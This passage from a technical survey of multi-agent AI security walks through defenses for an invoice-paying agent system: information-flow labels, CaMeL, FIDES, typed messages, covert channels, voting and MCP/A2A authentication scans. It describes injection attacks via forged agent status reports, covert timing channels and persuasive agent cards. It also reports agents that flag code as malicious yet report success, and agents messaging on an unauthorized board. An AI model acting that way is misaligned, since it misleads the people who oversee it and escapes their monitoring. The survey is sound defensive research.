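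Agents send each other status reports and error messages, and a coordinator uses these to decide what happens next. Triedman and colleagues put text that imitated such a report on a web page or in a file. The agent that read it passed it on, and the coordinator treated it as a genuine report from another agent. The attacker controlled only this text, not the agents or the connections between them.

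The experiment covered five configurations of AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. Each combination of model, user request and message format ran ten times. When the text was on a web page, the systems ran the attacker's code in 45 to 64% of trials, averaged over the models, although averaging the individual results in the same table gives 49 to 77%. Older injection templates, which address the agent directly, succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

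A cautious model didn't protect the system. GPT-4o never ran harmful code when a user openly asked for it, but ran it in 58 to 90% of the web trials. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, then reported success to the coordinator, which had the agent run it.

These models date from 2024, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 types of attack on a system of six agents. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but this study also used 2024-generation models. The tests by Lun and colleagues on Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that teams of newer models can still fail badly when someone rewrites their messages, but not how far a hidden sentence in an email would spread if no one rewrote them.

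### Integrity labels

Kenneth Biba published a model in 1977 for keeping unreliable data away from important decisions. It gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. In the strict version, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. A more flexible version lets a program read anything but lowers the program's level to that of the least trusted data it has read.

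The flexible version suits agents, whose work consists largely of reading other people's text. An *integrity label* records how far the source of a piece of data can be trusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two labels, trusted (`T`) and untrusted (`U`). Anything derived from both is untrusted:

`T ⊔ U = U`

The symbol `⊔` means the label of the combination. If the payer's model reads the supplier's email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, including its decision to call the payment tool. A rule that payments require a trusted decision then blocks the call, even if the email contained no instruction.

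With one label per agent, however, the company couldn't pay any invoices. The reader becomes untrusted when it opens the email, the coordinator when it reads the record, and the payer when it reads the coordinator's message. The company therefore needs labels on individual values and a rule for each part of the payment:

| Part of the payment | Where it may come from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The email | The checker and the €5,000 limit restrict the damage, and the money still goes to the supplier |
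| Invoice number | The email | The payment service refuses to pay the same number twice |
| Account | The supplier register only | It decides who gets the money |
| Decision to pay | The finance manager's instruction | A stranger's email must not start a payment |

Code outside the model has to assign the labels, and the message signature has to cover them. Otherwise a compromised coordinator could relabel the thief's account as trusted. Labels must also stay attached to stored data, so that 9020 remains untrusted even if the coordinator copies it into the supplier register. The history-dependent rule in the previous section also covers this case, but someone had to think of that rule, whereas a label applies wherever the value goes.

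### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, decides what to do before any untrusted text arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design. If the finance manager asks it to pay today's invoices, it works like this:

1. A *privileged model* reads only the manager's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the emails, extracts the details, looks up each account and pays.
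2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see the emails.
3. Where the plan needs something from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools. This model returns values in a fixed structure.
4. The interpreter attaches to each value a record of its sources and of who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they describe data and don't grant permission in the way a capability token does.
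5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in an email reaches only the quarantined model. It can change the amount that model returns, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policy in step 5 is still necessary because a false value in a correct plan can send money to a thief.

CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the plan for such flows before any tool runs. One of its example rules forbids a money transfer if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source:

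`AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))`

`AG` means that the condition holds at every point of every possible run, `¬` means "not" and `∨` means "or". The rule would stop the thief, but it would also block every emailed invoice, since the amount always comes from the email. The company would have to drop the second condition and rely on the checker for the amount.

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 harmless tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, although its reference for the figure leads to a different paper. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. This result may understate what CaMeL can do, because the researchers had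 to adapt its code to their setup and were presenting a competing system, which completed 59.

Several agents can use CaMeL together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapted AgentDojo's tasks for a coordinator and sub-agents. The agents completed substantially fewer tasks when each had its own CaMeL protection, and extending the protection to the messages between them generally caused a smaller further drop.

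A fixed plan is harder to write when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the method to agents that operate a computer. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. At about 24 of the 40 branches, a model's answer determined which path the plan took. An attacker who can influence that model's input may therefore choose among the planned actions, even without adding a new one.

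### How FIDES labels an agent's data

FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. It keeps a label for the agent's *context*, meaning everything its model has read so far in the task:

1. The context starts as trusted, because it contains only the user's request and the developer's instructions.
2. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the labels. If the data would lower the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
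3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also send a question about the contents to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new variable.
4. If the model needs to see the contents, it can open the variable, but the context then becomes untrusted for the rest of the task.
5. Before each tool call, a policy compares the labels of the context and the arguments with what the tool requires.

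The policy can set different requirements for each argument. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient must be trusted, while the text may come from a web search. The invoice rule works the same way, requiring a trusted account but allowing the amount to come from an untrusted source.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. Costa and colleagues got these counts after reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand and excluding some attacks, including those that altered a text without changing the agent's actions. The policies in this test also didn't check the arguments of tool calls. The result therefore shows that injected text couldn't trigger a forbidden action, but it provides little evidence about whether injected text could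 put a false account number in a legitimate payment.

The policy checks reduced the share of harmless tasks completed:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 42% for the basic agent with the policy, and to 50% for FIDES. Some of this loss was intentional, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variables or opening them unnecessarily. OpenAI's o1, a better model, made fewer such mistakes, and with it FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

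The test also made labeling easier than it would be in a company. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it has to mark more data as untrusted or risk missing a field an attacker uses.

AgentDojo may also have become too easy to show what the policies add. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own system, ELBA, on the Slack tasks. In both systems, every model resisted all 105 attacks even without policy enforcement.

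### Typed messages

Both systems depend on the quarantined model returning something narrower than the original text. A *typed message* fixes in advance what each field can contain. The reader could send this:

`{"supplier": 212, "invoice": 7731, "amount": 1840.00, "bank_change": true}`

The supplier field accepts only the number of an existing entry in the supplier register. The payer's software looks up the account there, so the message has no field in which the thief could put 9020. The last field can only be true or false, and if it is true, the finance manager calls the supplier. If an attacker sets it to true without cause, the company makes an unnecessary phone call.

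We can estimate how much an attacker could express in each field. A choice among 400 suppliers carries fewer than 9 bits, and an amount of up to €5,000 in whole cents carries about 19. A free-text field of 1,000 characters, with 100 possible characters in each position, carries more than 6,600 bits, easily enough to hold instructions. FIDES can include a value's type in its label, so a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but refuse a sentence from it.

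*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. It also limits list length, because a long list of numbers could encode text. In one example, an online shopping agent needs to use customer reviews. A quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The shopping agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews.

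In another example, an agent repairs software using bug reports from strangers. The quarantined model returns the bug type, the file number and the relevant lines. A planner that hasn't seen the report then writes several repair plans, and a judge that has seen it returns only the number of the best plan. No injection succeeded in tests of these designs, as expected, since free text can't reach the agent that acts.

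A typed value can still be false. A hostile reviewer can get a good product a score of 0, and Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading data from their threat model. On the invoice, an account field that accepted any number in the format of a bank account would keep out instructions but let in the thief's account. Limiting the field to entries in the register keeps out both.

The company also loses any information that doesn't fit the fields. A supplier might write that half the goods arrived damaged and that the company should pay only €920 for now. The reader's message has no field for this, so someone has to add one or read the email.

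### When everything becomes untrusted

Once a value is labeled untrusted, the label normally stays and passes to everything derived from that value. In a long task, it can eventually spread to most of the agents' information, a problem engineers call *label creep*. An agent's context makes this worse because the model mixes everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that strict rules can stop an agent from following legitimate outside documentation.

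In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through a group of agents, without using language models. Most simulations used 1,000 artificial tasks of 20 tool calls each, and some of those calls introduced a restrictive label. Agents passed their labels on with the information they sent, and nothing could remove a label. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one.

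With five agents and four labeled calls, the share of affected calls was about 5 percentage points higher when the agents were arranged in a star around a coordinator than when they communicated directly. The invoice system is also a star, so its coordinator picks up the label of every message it relays. Across the arrangements, direct connections were closely associated with less spread (a rank correlation of −0.96), but they also give the company more links to monitor.

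Using more agents reduced the spread, because each has a separate context, and so did giving the labeled tools to a few specialized agents. Even the best arrangement didn't stop the spread completely. Gregory and colleagues counted affected calls rather than failed tasks. An affected call fails only if a policy forbids it, so the number of failed tasks depends on the policies as well as the arrangement.

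The choice of rule can greatly affect how many harmless tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks with neither policy, 62.5% under a rule based on where the data came from, and 33.2% under FIDES's rule against consequential actions in an untrusted context, applied without FIDES's method of hiding data in variables. These results don't establish that the two rules protect equally well, but they do show that an agent can complete far fewer harmless tasks when a rule judges the whole context and only a few values matter.

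Narrow extraction is the remedy that adds the least overhead, because the acting agent never sees the untrusted text and so keeps its trusted label. ELBA instead delays the restriction, letting a sub-agent use tools freely until it reads untrusted data, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model never has any tools. Researchers have also tried to identify which messages influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone. The new answer may have a less restrictive label, but this method requires extra analysis and a second run of the model.

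### Releasing a value by hand

Some tasks need untrusted data to become trusted, such as when a supplier really has changed banks. *Endorsement* is a decision to treat specific untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which adds endorsement to FIDES. The agent can ask the user to endorse the contents of a variable before opening it. If the user agrees, the context stays trusted.

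Endorsing a message can save the user many interruptions. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each require a protected tool. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten tool calls, whereas endorsing the email takes one decision. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks, and FIDES completed 75.7%.

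Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier studies exaggerated how much labels reduce task completion. Those studies counted a protected agent's task as failed if it needed any approval, but let the unprotected agent take every action without asking. Many real products ask for approval before consequential actions. Compared with requiring approval for every such action, labels increase the number of tasks an agent can complete alone. With o3-mini and no human decisions allowed, an agent that needed those approvals completed 24.3% of the tasks, while FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

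The comparison assumes that people approve the right things. Kolluri and colleagues simulated the approvals instead of testing real users, who may tire of frequent requests. Tallam and Miller suggest reserving the strictest approval for irreversible actions such as bank transfers, with a quick confirmation for smaller changes and none for reading public data. They didn't test whether people would then pay more attention.

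Endorsement also makes each mistake more harmful. If the finance manager endorses the thief's whole email, any hidden instruction in it has the same authority as the manager's own request, and one bad decision can allow all ten jobs to go ahead. The manager should therefore release only the account number, and only for this supplier, once the supplier has confirmed it. The approval page can show that 9020 came from an email and differs from the account in the register, because the labels contain that information.

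## What the protocols do not reach in practice

In July 2026, some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Redwood Research, whose researcher took part in the investigation, adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using such boards in training since May.

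A protocol governs only the traffic that passes through it. Even if the invoice company signs every message and checks every tool call, the reader agent can still leave a note for the payer agent in the comment field of the supplier register if both have access to it. Agents can also pass messages through shared folders, logs and outside websites. Similarly, an agent with shell access can bypass the check in a configuration tool.

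### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave the general statement: how can a system run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller? He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- **Storage channels** are places that one program writes and another reads, such as the comment field.
- **Legitimate channels** carry information as part of the job. Lampson's example is the bill that a service produces, which could contain hidden data about the customer.
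- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. A program can, for instance, vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the load.

If a confined program calls an unvetted program, the system must confine that program too.

Strict message formats slow covert channels but don't remove them. A reader that can send only a typed record with no free text can still choose to send it in an even or an odd second, which gives the payer one bit per message. A four-digit number takes 14 messages. The company could close this channel by releasing records only on the full minute, but each record would then wait 30 seconds on average. Steven Lipner drew the same conclusion in a 1975 reply to Lampson. According to a summary in Purdue University lecture slides, a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing covert channels slows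 it down unreasonably.

A more practical defense is to ensure that the recipient of a secret message can't act on it. If the reader smuggles the thief's account number to the payer, the payment still can't go there, because the payment service accepts only confirmed accounts from the supplier register. This defense doesn't protect confidential data, because the leak itself does the harm. An agent that can read salaries and has any contact with the outside can leak them slowly.

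### Harm within everyone's permissions

Agents can also cause harm together through approved channels. Suppose the company pays an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery note. The coordinator may order supplies for up to €500, the checker may confirm deliveries, and the payer may pay matching invoices. A dishonest registered supplier sends a product notice with hidden instructions, which both the coordinator and the checker read. The coordinator orders toner for €480, the checker confirms a delivery that never took place, and the payer pays the supplier's invoice.

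Every certificate in this case is valid, every record carries the right signature and every amount is within its limit. Identity checks and signatures establish who acted and what each agent wrote, but they can't show that three permitted actions add up to a fraud. Banning the combination wouldn't work either, because honest purchases follow the same sequence. This purchase differs from an honest one in that no toner arrived at the warehouse, so confirmation of delivery has to come from a source that the agents can't write to, such as an employee who scans the parcel.

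Full compliance with a protocol doesn't prevent this kind of harm. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, used language models to turn the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks. They assumed that every party met all the requirements and switched on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. They still found 11 vulnerabilities. For example, an agent can advertise a skill it doesn't have, receive confidential data along with a task and return an invented result, all without a protocol error. Experts rejected about a quarter of the method's candidates (73.3% precision). The 11 vulnerabilities are in the specification, and a company's own checks may block some of them. A2A's steering committee is working with the researchers on the reported problems.

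A signed card can also contain a sales pitch aimed at the coordinator's model. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, collected 310 public agent cards and had two people rate each one. The raters judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency service and included the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation".

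The researchers then tested language models as judges of the cards. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the 28 doubtful cards and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, too many for a system that admits agents automatically. The judges check only the card, so an agent with an accurate card can still misbehave once it has the task.

### Majority votes among agents

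A company might have several agents check each invoice and follow the majority. Computer scientists call the general problem *Byzantine agreement*: participants must reach the same decision although some of them may crash, lie or tell different participants different things. To tolerate `f` faulty participants, the group generally needs

`n ≥ 3f + 1`

members. The faulty ones may never answer, so nobody can afford to wait for more than `n − f` replies. But the missing replies may come from honest participants that are merely slow, in which case `f` of the replies received are false. The other `n − 2f` have to outnumber them, so `n − 2f > f`, which means `n > 3f`. Four participants can therefore tolerate one faulty member.

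The requirement drops to `2f + 1` checkers, or three to outvote one, if a trusted component, such as the decision point, counts signed votes and every vote arrives on time.

Both formulas take `f` as given, and with language models this is the weak point. Suppose each of four checkers wrongly approves a false invoice 5% of the time, and a payment needs three approvals. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least three errors is:

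`4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0005`

If four checkers each approve one false invoice in 20, their errors are independent, and payment requires three approvals, about one false invoice in 2,000 gets through. If the checkers are copies of one model that always err together, one in 20 gets through, and neither adding more copies nor requiring a unanimous vote lowers that rate.

Real models fall between these extremes, and several studies put them close to the second. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote can't identify which one.

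Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture shared more errors, which favors a mixed group. But it also found more shared errors among accurate models, the ones a company would want as checkers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging other models' answers were about as correlated when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one. The two studies used different tasks, so a company would have to measure how often its models share errors on its own invoices.

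Such measurements can also guide how many approvals to require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models on four tasks to choose thresholds for cases where a false approval and a false refusal do different amounts of harm. For payments, a high threshold makes sense, although it delays more invoices.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes. An attacker can test a hidden instruction on several models before sending it and look for wording that misleads all of them, so the models' errors could overlap more under attack. Voting still helps when one machine crashes or an intruder takes it over, but it is a poor defense against a hidden instruction in a document that every voting model reads.

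### What the company still has to trust

Even a complete set of checks depends on people and components that nothing else in the system verifies. If the finance manager types €50,000 instead of €5,000 and signs the policy, every component will enforce the wrong limit. A small omission can do as much damage, as Muruaga's test with one forbidden pair missing showed.

Mistakes of this kind happen in live systems. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a server for customer records that its owner had meant for internal use but left without any login. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Most of the other open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data.

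The company also trusts whoever issues identities and tokens. An intruder who controls the SPIRE server can obtain a genuine certificate in the payer's name. Zhou and colleagues tested the login process of 119 MCP servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws involved *dynamic client registration*, which lets a new program register for access without a prior arrangement. Many of the flaws could expose data or let an attacker take over an account. The researchers could test only servers that supported this kind of registration and let outsiders complete a login, so the 119 servers aren't a random sample.

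Hosting platforms often handle login for the servers they host. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached 76 servers from two public registries. Of the 56 hosted by Smithery, a commercial platform, 53 required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts one login gateway in front of all its servers, so developers don't have to build their own, but an error in the gateway could affect every server behind it. The login also keeps outsiders from scanning a server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions, so a company needs credentials before it can inspect a server it plans to connect.

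Enforcement code and the tools behind it can contain ordinary software bugs, as Leong's monitor did. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, ran automated attacks on 414 public MCP servers and reported 68 vulnerabilities, including ways to inject database commands. A decision point can approve a query that looks harmless, and the database tool can then run part of it as a command. Padilla worked alone, and 49 of the 68 reports were still confidential when he published, so outsiders can check only some of them.

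People who approve requests are the hardest part to test. If the finance manager receives 200 requests a week and spends two minutes on each, the work takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. At ten seconds each, barely enough to read an amount and a name, it takes 33 minutes. Nguyen and colleagues' catalogue of threats doesn't measure how often people go from careful review to a quick glance, and Kolluri and colleagues only simulated the approvals. The company could measure this itself by adding a few false invoices to the queue each month and counting how many the manager rejects. It could test its policies the same way, by submitting a request that the rules should refuse and seeing at once whether it gets through.

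### How many servers ask for credentials

Researchers have scanned the internet for MCP servers several times, with results that depend on how they searched. In the largest scan, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, contacted 332,130 addresses on 12 November 2026:

| Scan | Servers or addresses | Open without credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Sohail, June 2025 | 76 | 9.2% |
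| Zhou and colleagues, published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.6% |
| Padilla, 21 July 2026 | 464 | 22.8% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues, November 2026 | 332,130 | 30.5% |

The last figure understates the share of open servers, because the total includes about 71,000 addresses that neither answered openly nor asked for credentials. Without them, 38.8% were open, close to Zhou and colleagues' result. Sohail's figure is low because the small sample included many Smithery servers.

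Many open servers are meant to be public, such as those that look up the weather or search a product catalogue, but some advertise control over the computer they run on. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, counted 12,520 public MCP services in April 2026, of which 687 advertised such control. Around 90 had tools with names such as `run_command`. Censys didn't try the tools, and at least one alarming server looked like a decoy set up to attract attackers.

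A server that requires credentials may still be poorly protected. In the scan by Zhou and colleagues, 30.5% of servers used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or key, which works for anyone who copies it. Padilla found no OAuth on 380 of the 414 servers he tested, and some of their fixed tokens were predictable or empty.

Public A2A agents are much rarer. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains and found only the 310 valid cards. They don't report how many were signed. The only count comes from Pico's *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, on the website of AgentLair, which sells trust services for agents. In May 2026, none of the 17 cards from other operators was signed, and six declared no login method. Signing is evidently uncommon, but even if the 17 were a random sample, the true share of signed cards could be as high as 16% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

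These figures cover only systems that outsiders can find by scanning. A company's internal agents don't appear in such scans and may be better or worse protected.

Delay figures come from test systems and cover single steps. They range from microseconds for Dantuluri and Sundi's broker to more than two minutes for Agentic-ZTA's language models. In tests by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, a model took 1.1 to 16.9 seconds to judge one agent card, though a coordinator can reuse the saved verdict until the card changes. For a payment that passes through four agents, the total would also include network connections, database lookups and any wait for a person. That wait is likely to be the longest part, so faster cryptography would hardly shorten the process.

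### Proposals and requirements

A specification can describe a security measure without requiring it. In technical specifications, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. Lotfi and colleagues point out that A2A makes critical security controls recommended or optional. MCP describes in detail how to use OAuth, but Padilla notes that a server doesn't have to use it.

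An IETF Internet-Draft with its author's surname in the file name is an individual proposal. If a working group adopts the draft, the name begins with `draft-ietf` instead. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may go through many changes before it becomes a standard.

| Document | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange and the two methods of binding tokens | Published IETF standards | Products that claim to support them |
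| MCPS, actor chains and the actor profile for delegation | Individual drafts | Nobody |
| Signed agent cards in A2A | Optional part of a published specification | Publishers that choose to sign |
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | Proposal for a project | Nobody |
| OWASP's entry on insecure inter-agent communication | Description of a risk, with advice | Nobody |

Most of the finished standards are general ones that predate today's agents, and most of the documents written for agents are proposals. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) cites two more individual drafts, Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol and Pidlisnyi's Agent Passport System. It also tests a prototype that keeps the authority an agent has inherited separate from the login for the current request. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks in a synthetic workflow with four parties. Several groups are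 solving the same problem in different ways, and two companies that choose different drafts won't be able to verify each other's delegation chains.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper proposing a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to software and AI agents, and asked for public comments. In December 2025, OWASP included insecure inter-agent communication in its list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. The entry gives security teams a common name for forged, altered and replayed messages between agents, but OWASP doesn't certify products against it.

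A company can make these measures compulsory for its own partners without waiting for a standard. Its contracts can state that it will reject unsigned cards and messages, and name the exact format and version it accepts. This works for a few regular suppliers, but a coordinator that looks for unfamiliar agents in a public catalogue has no contract to rely on. If it had required signed cards, it would have found none among the 17 that Pico examined.
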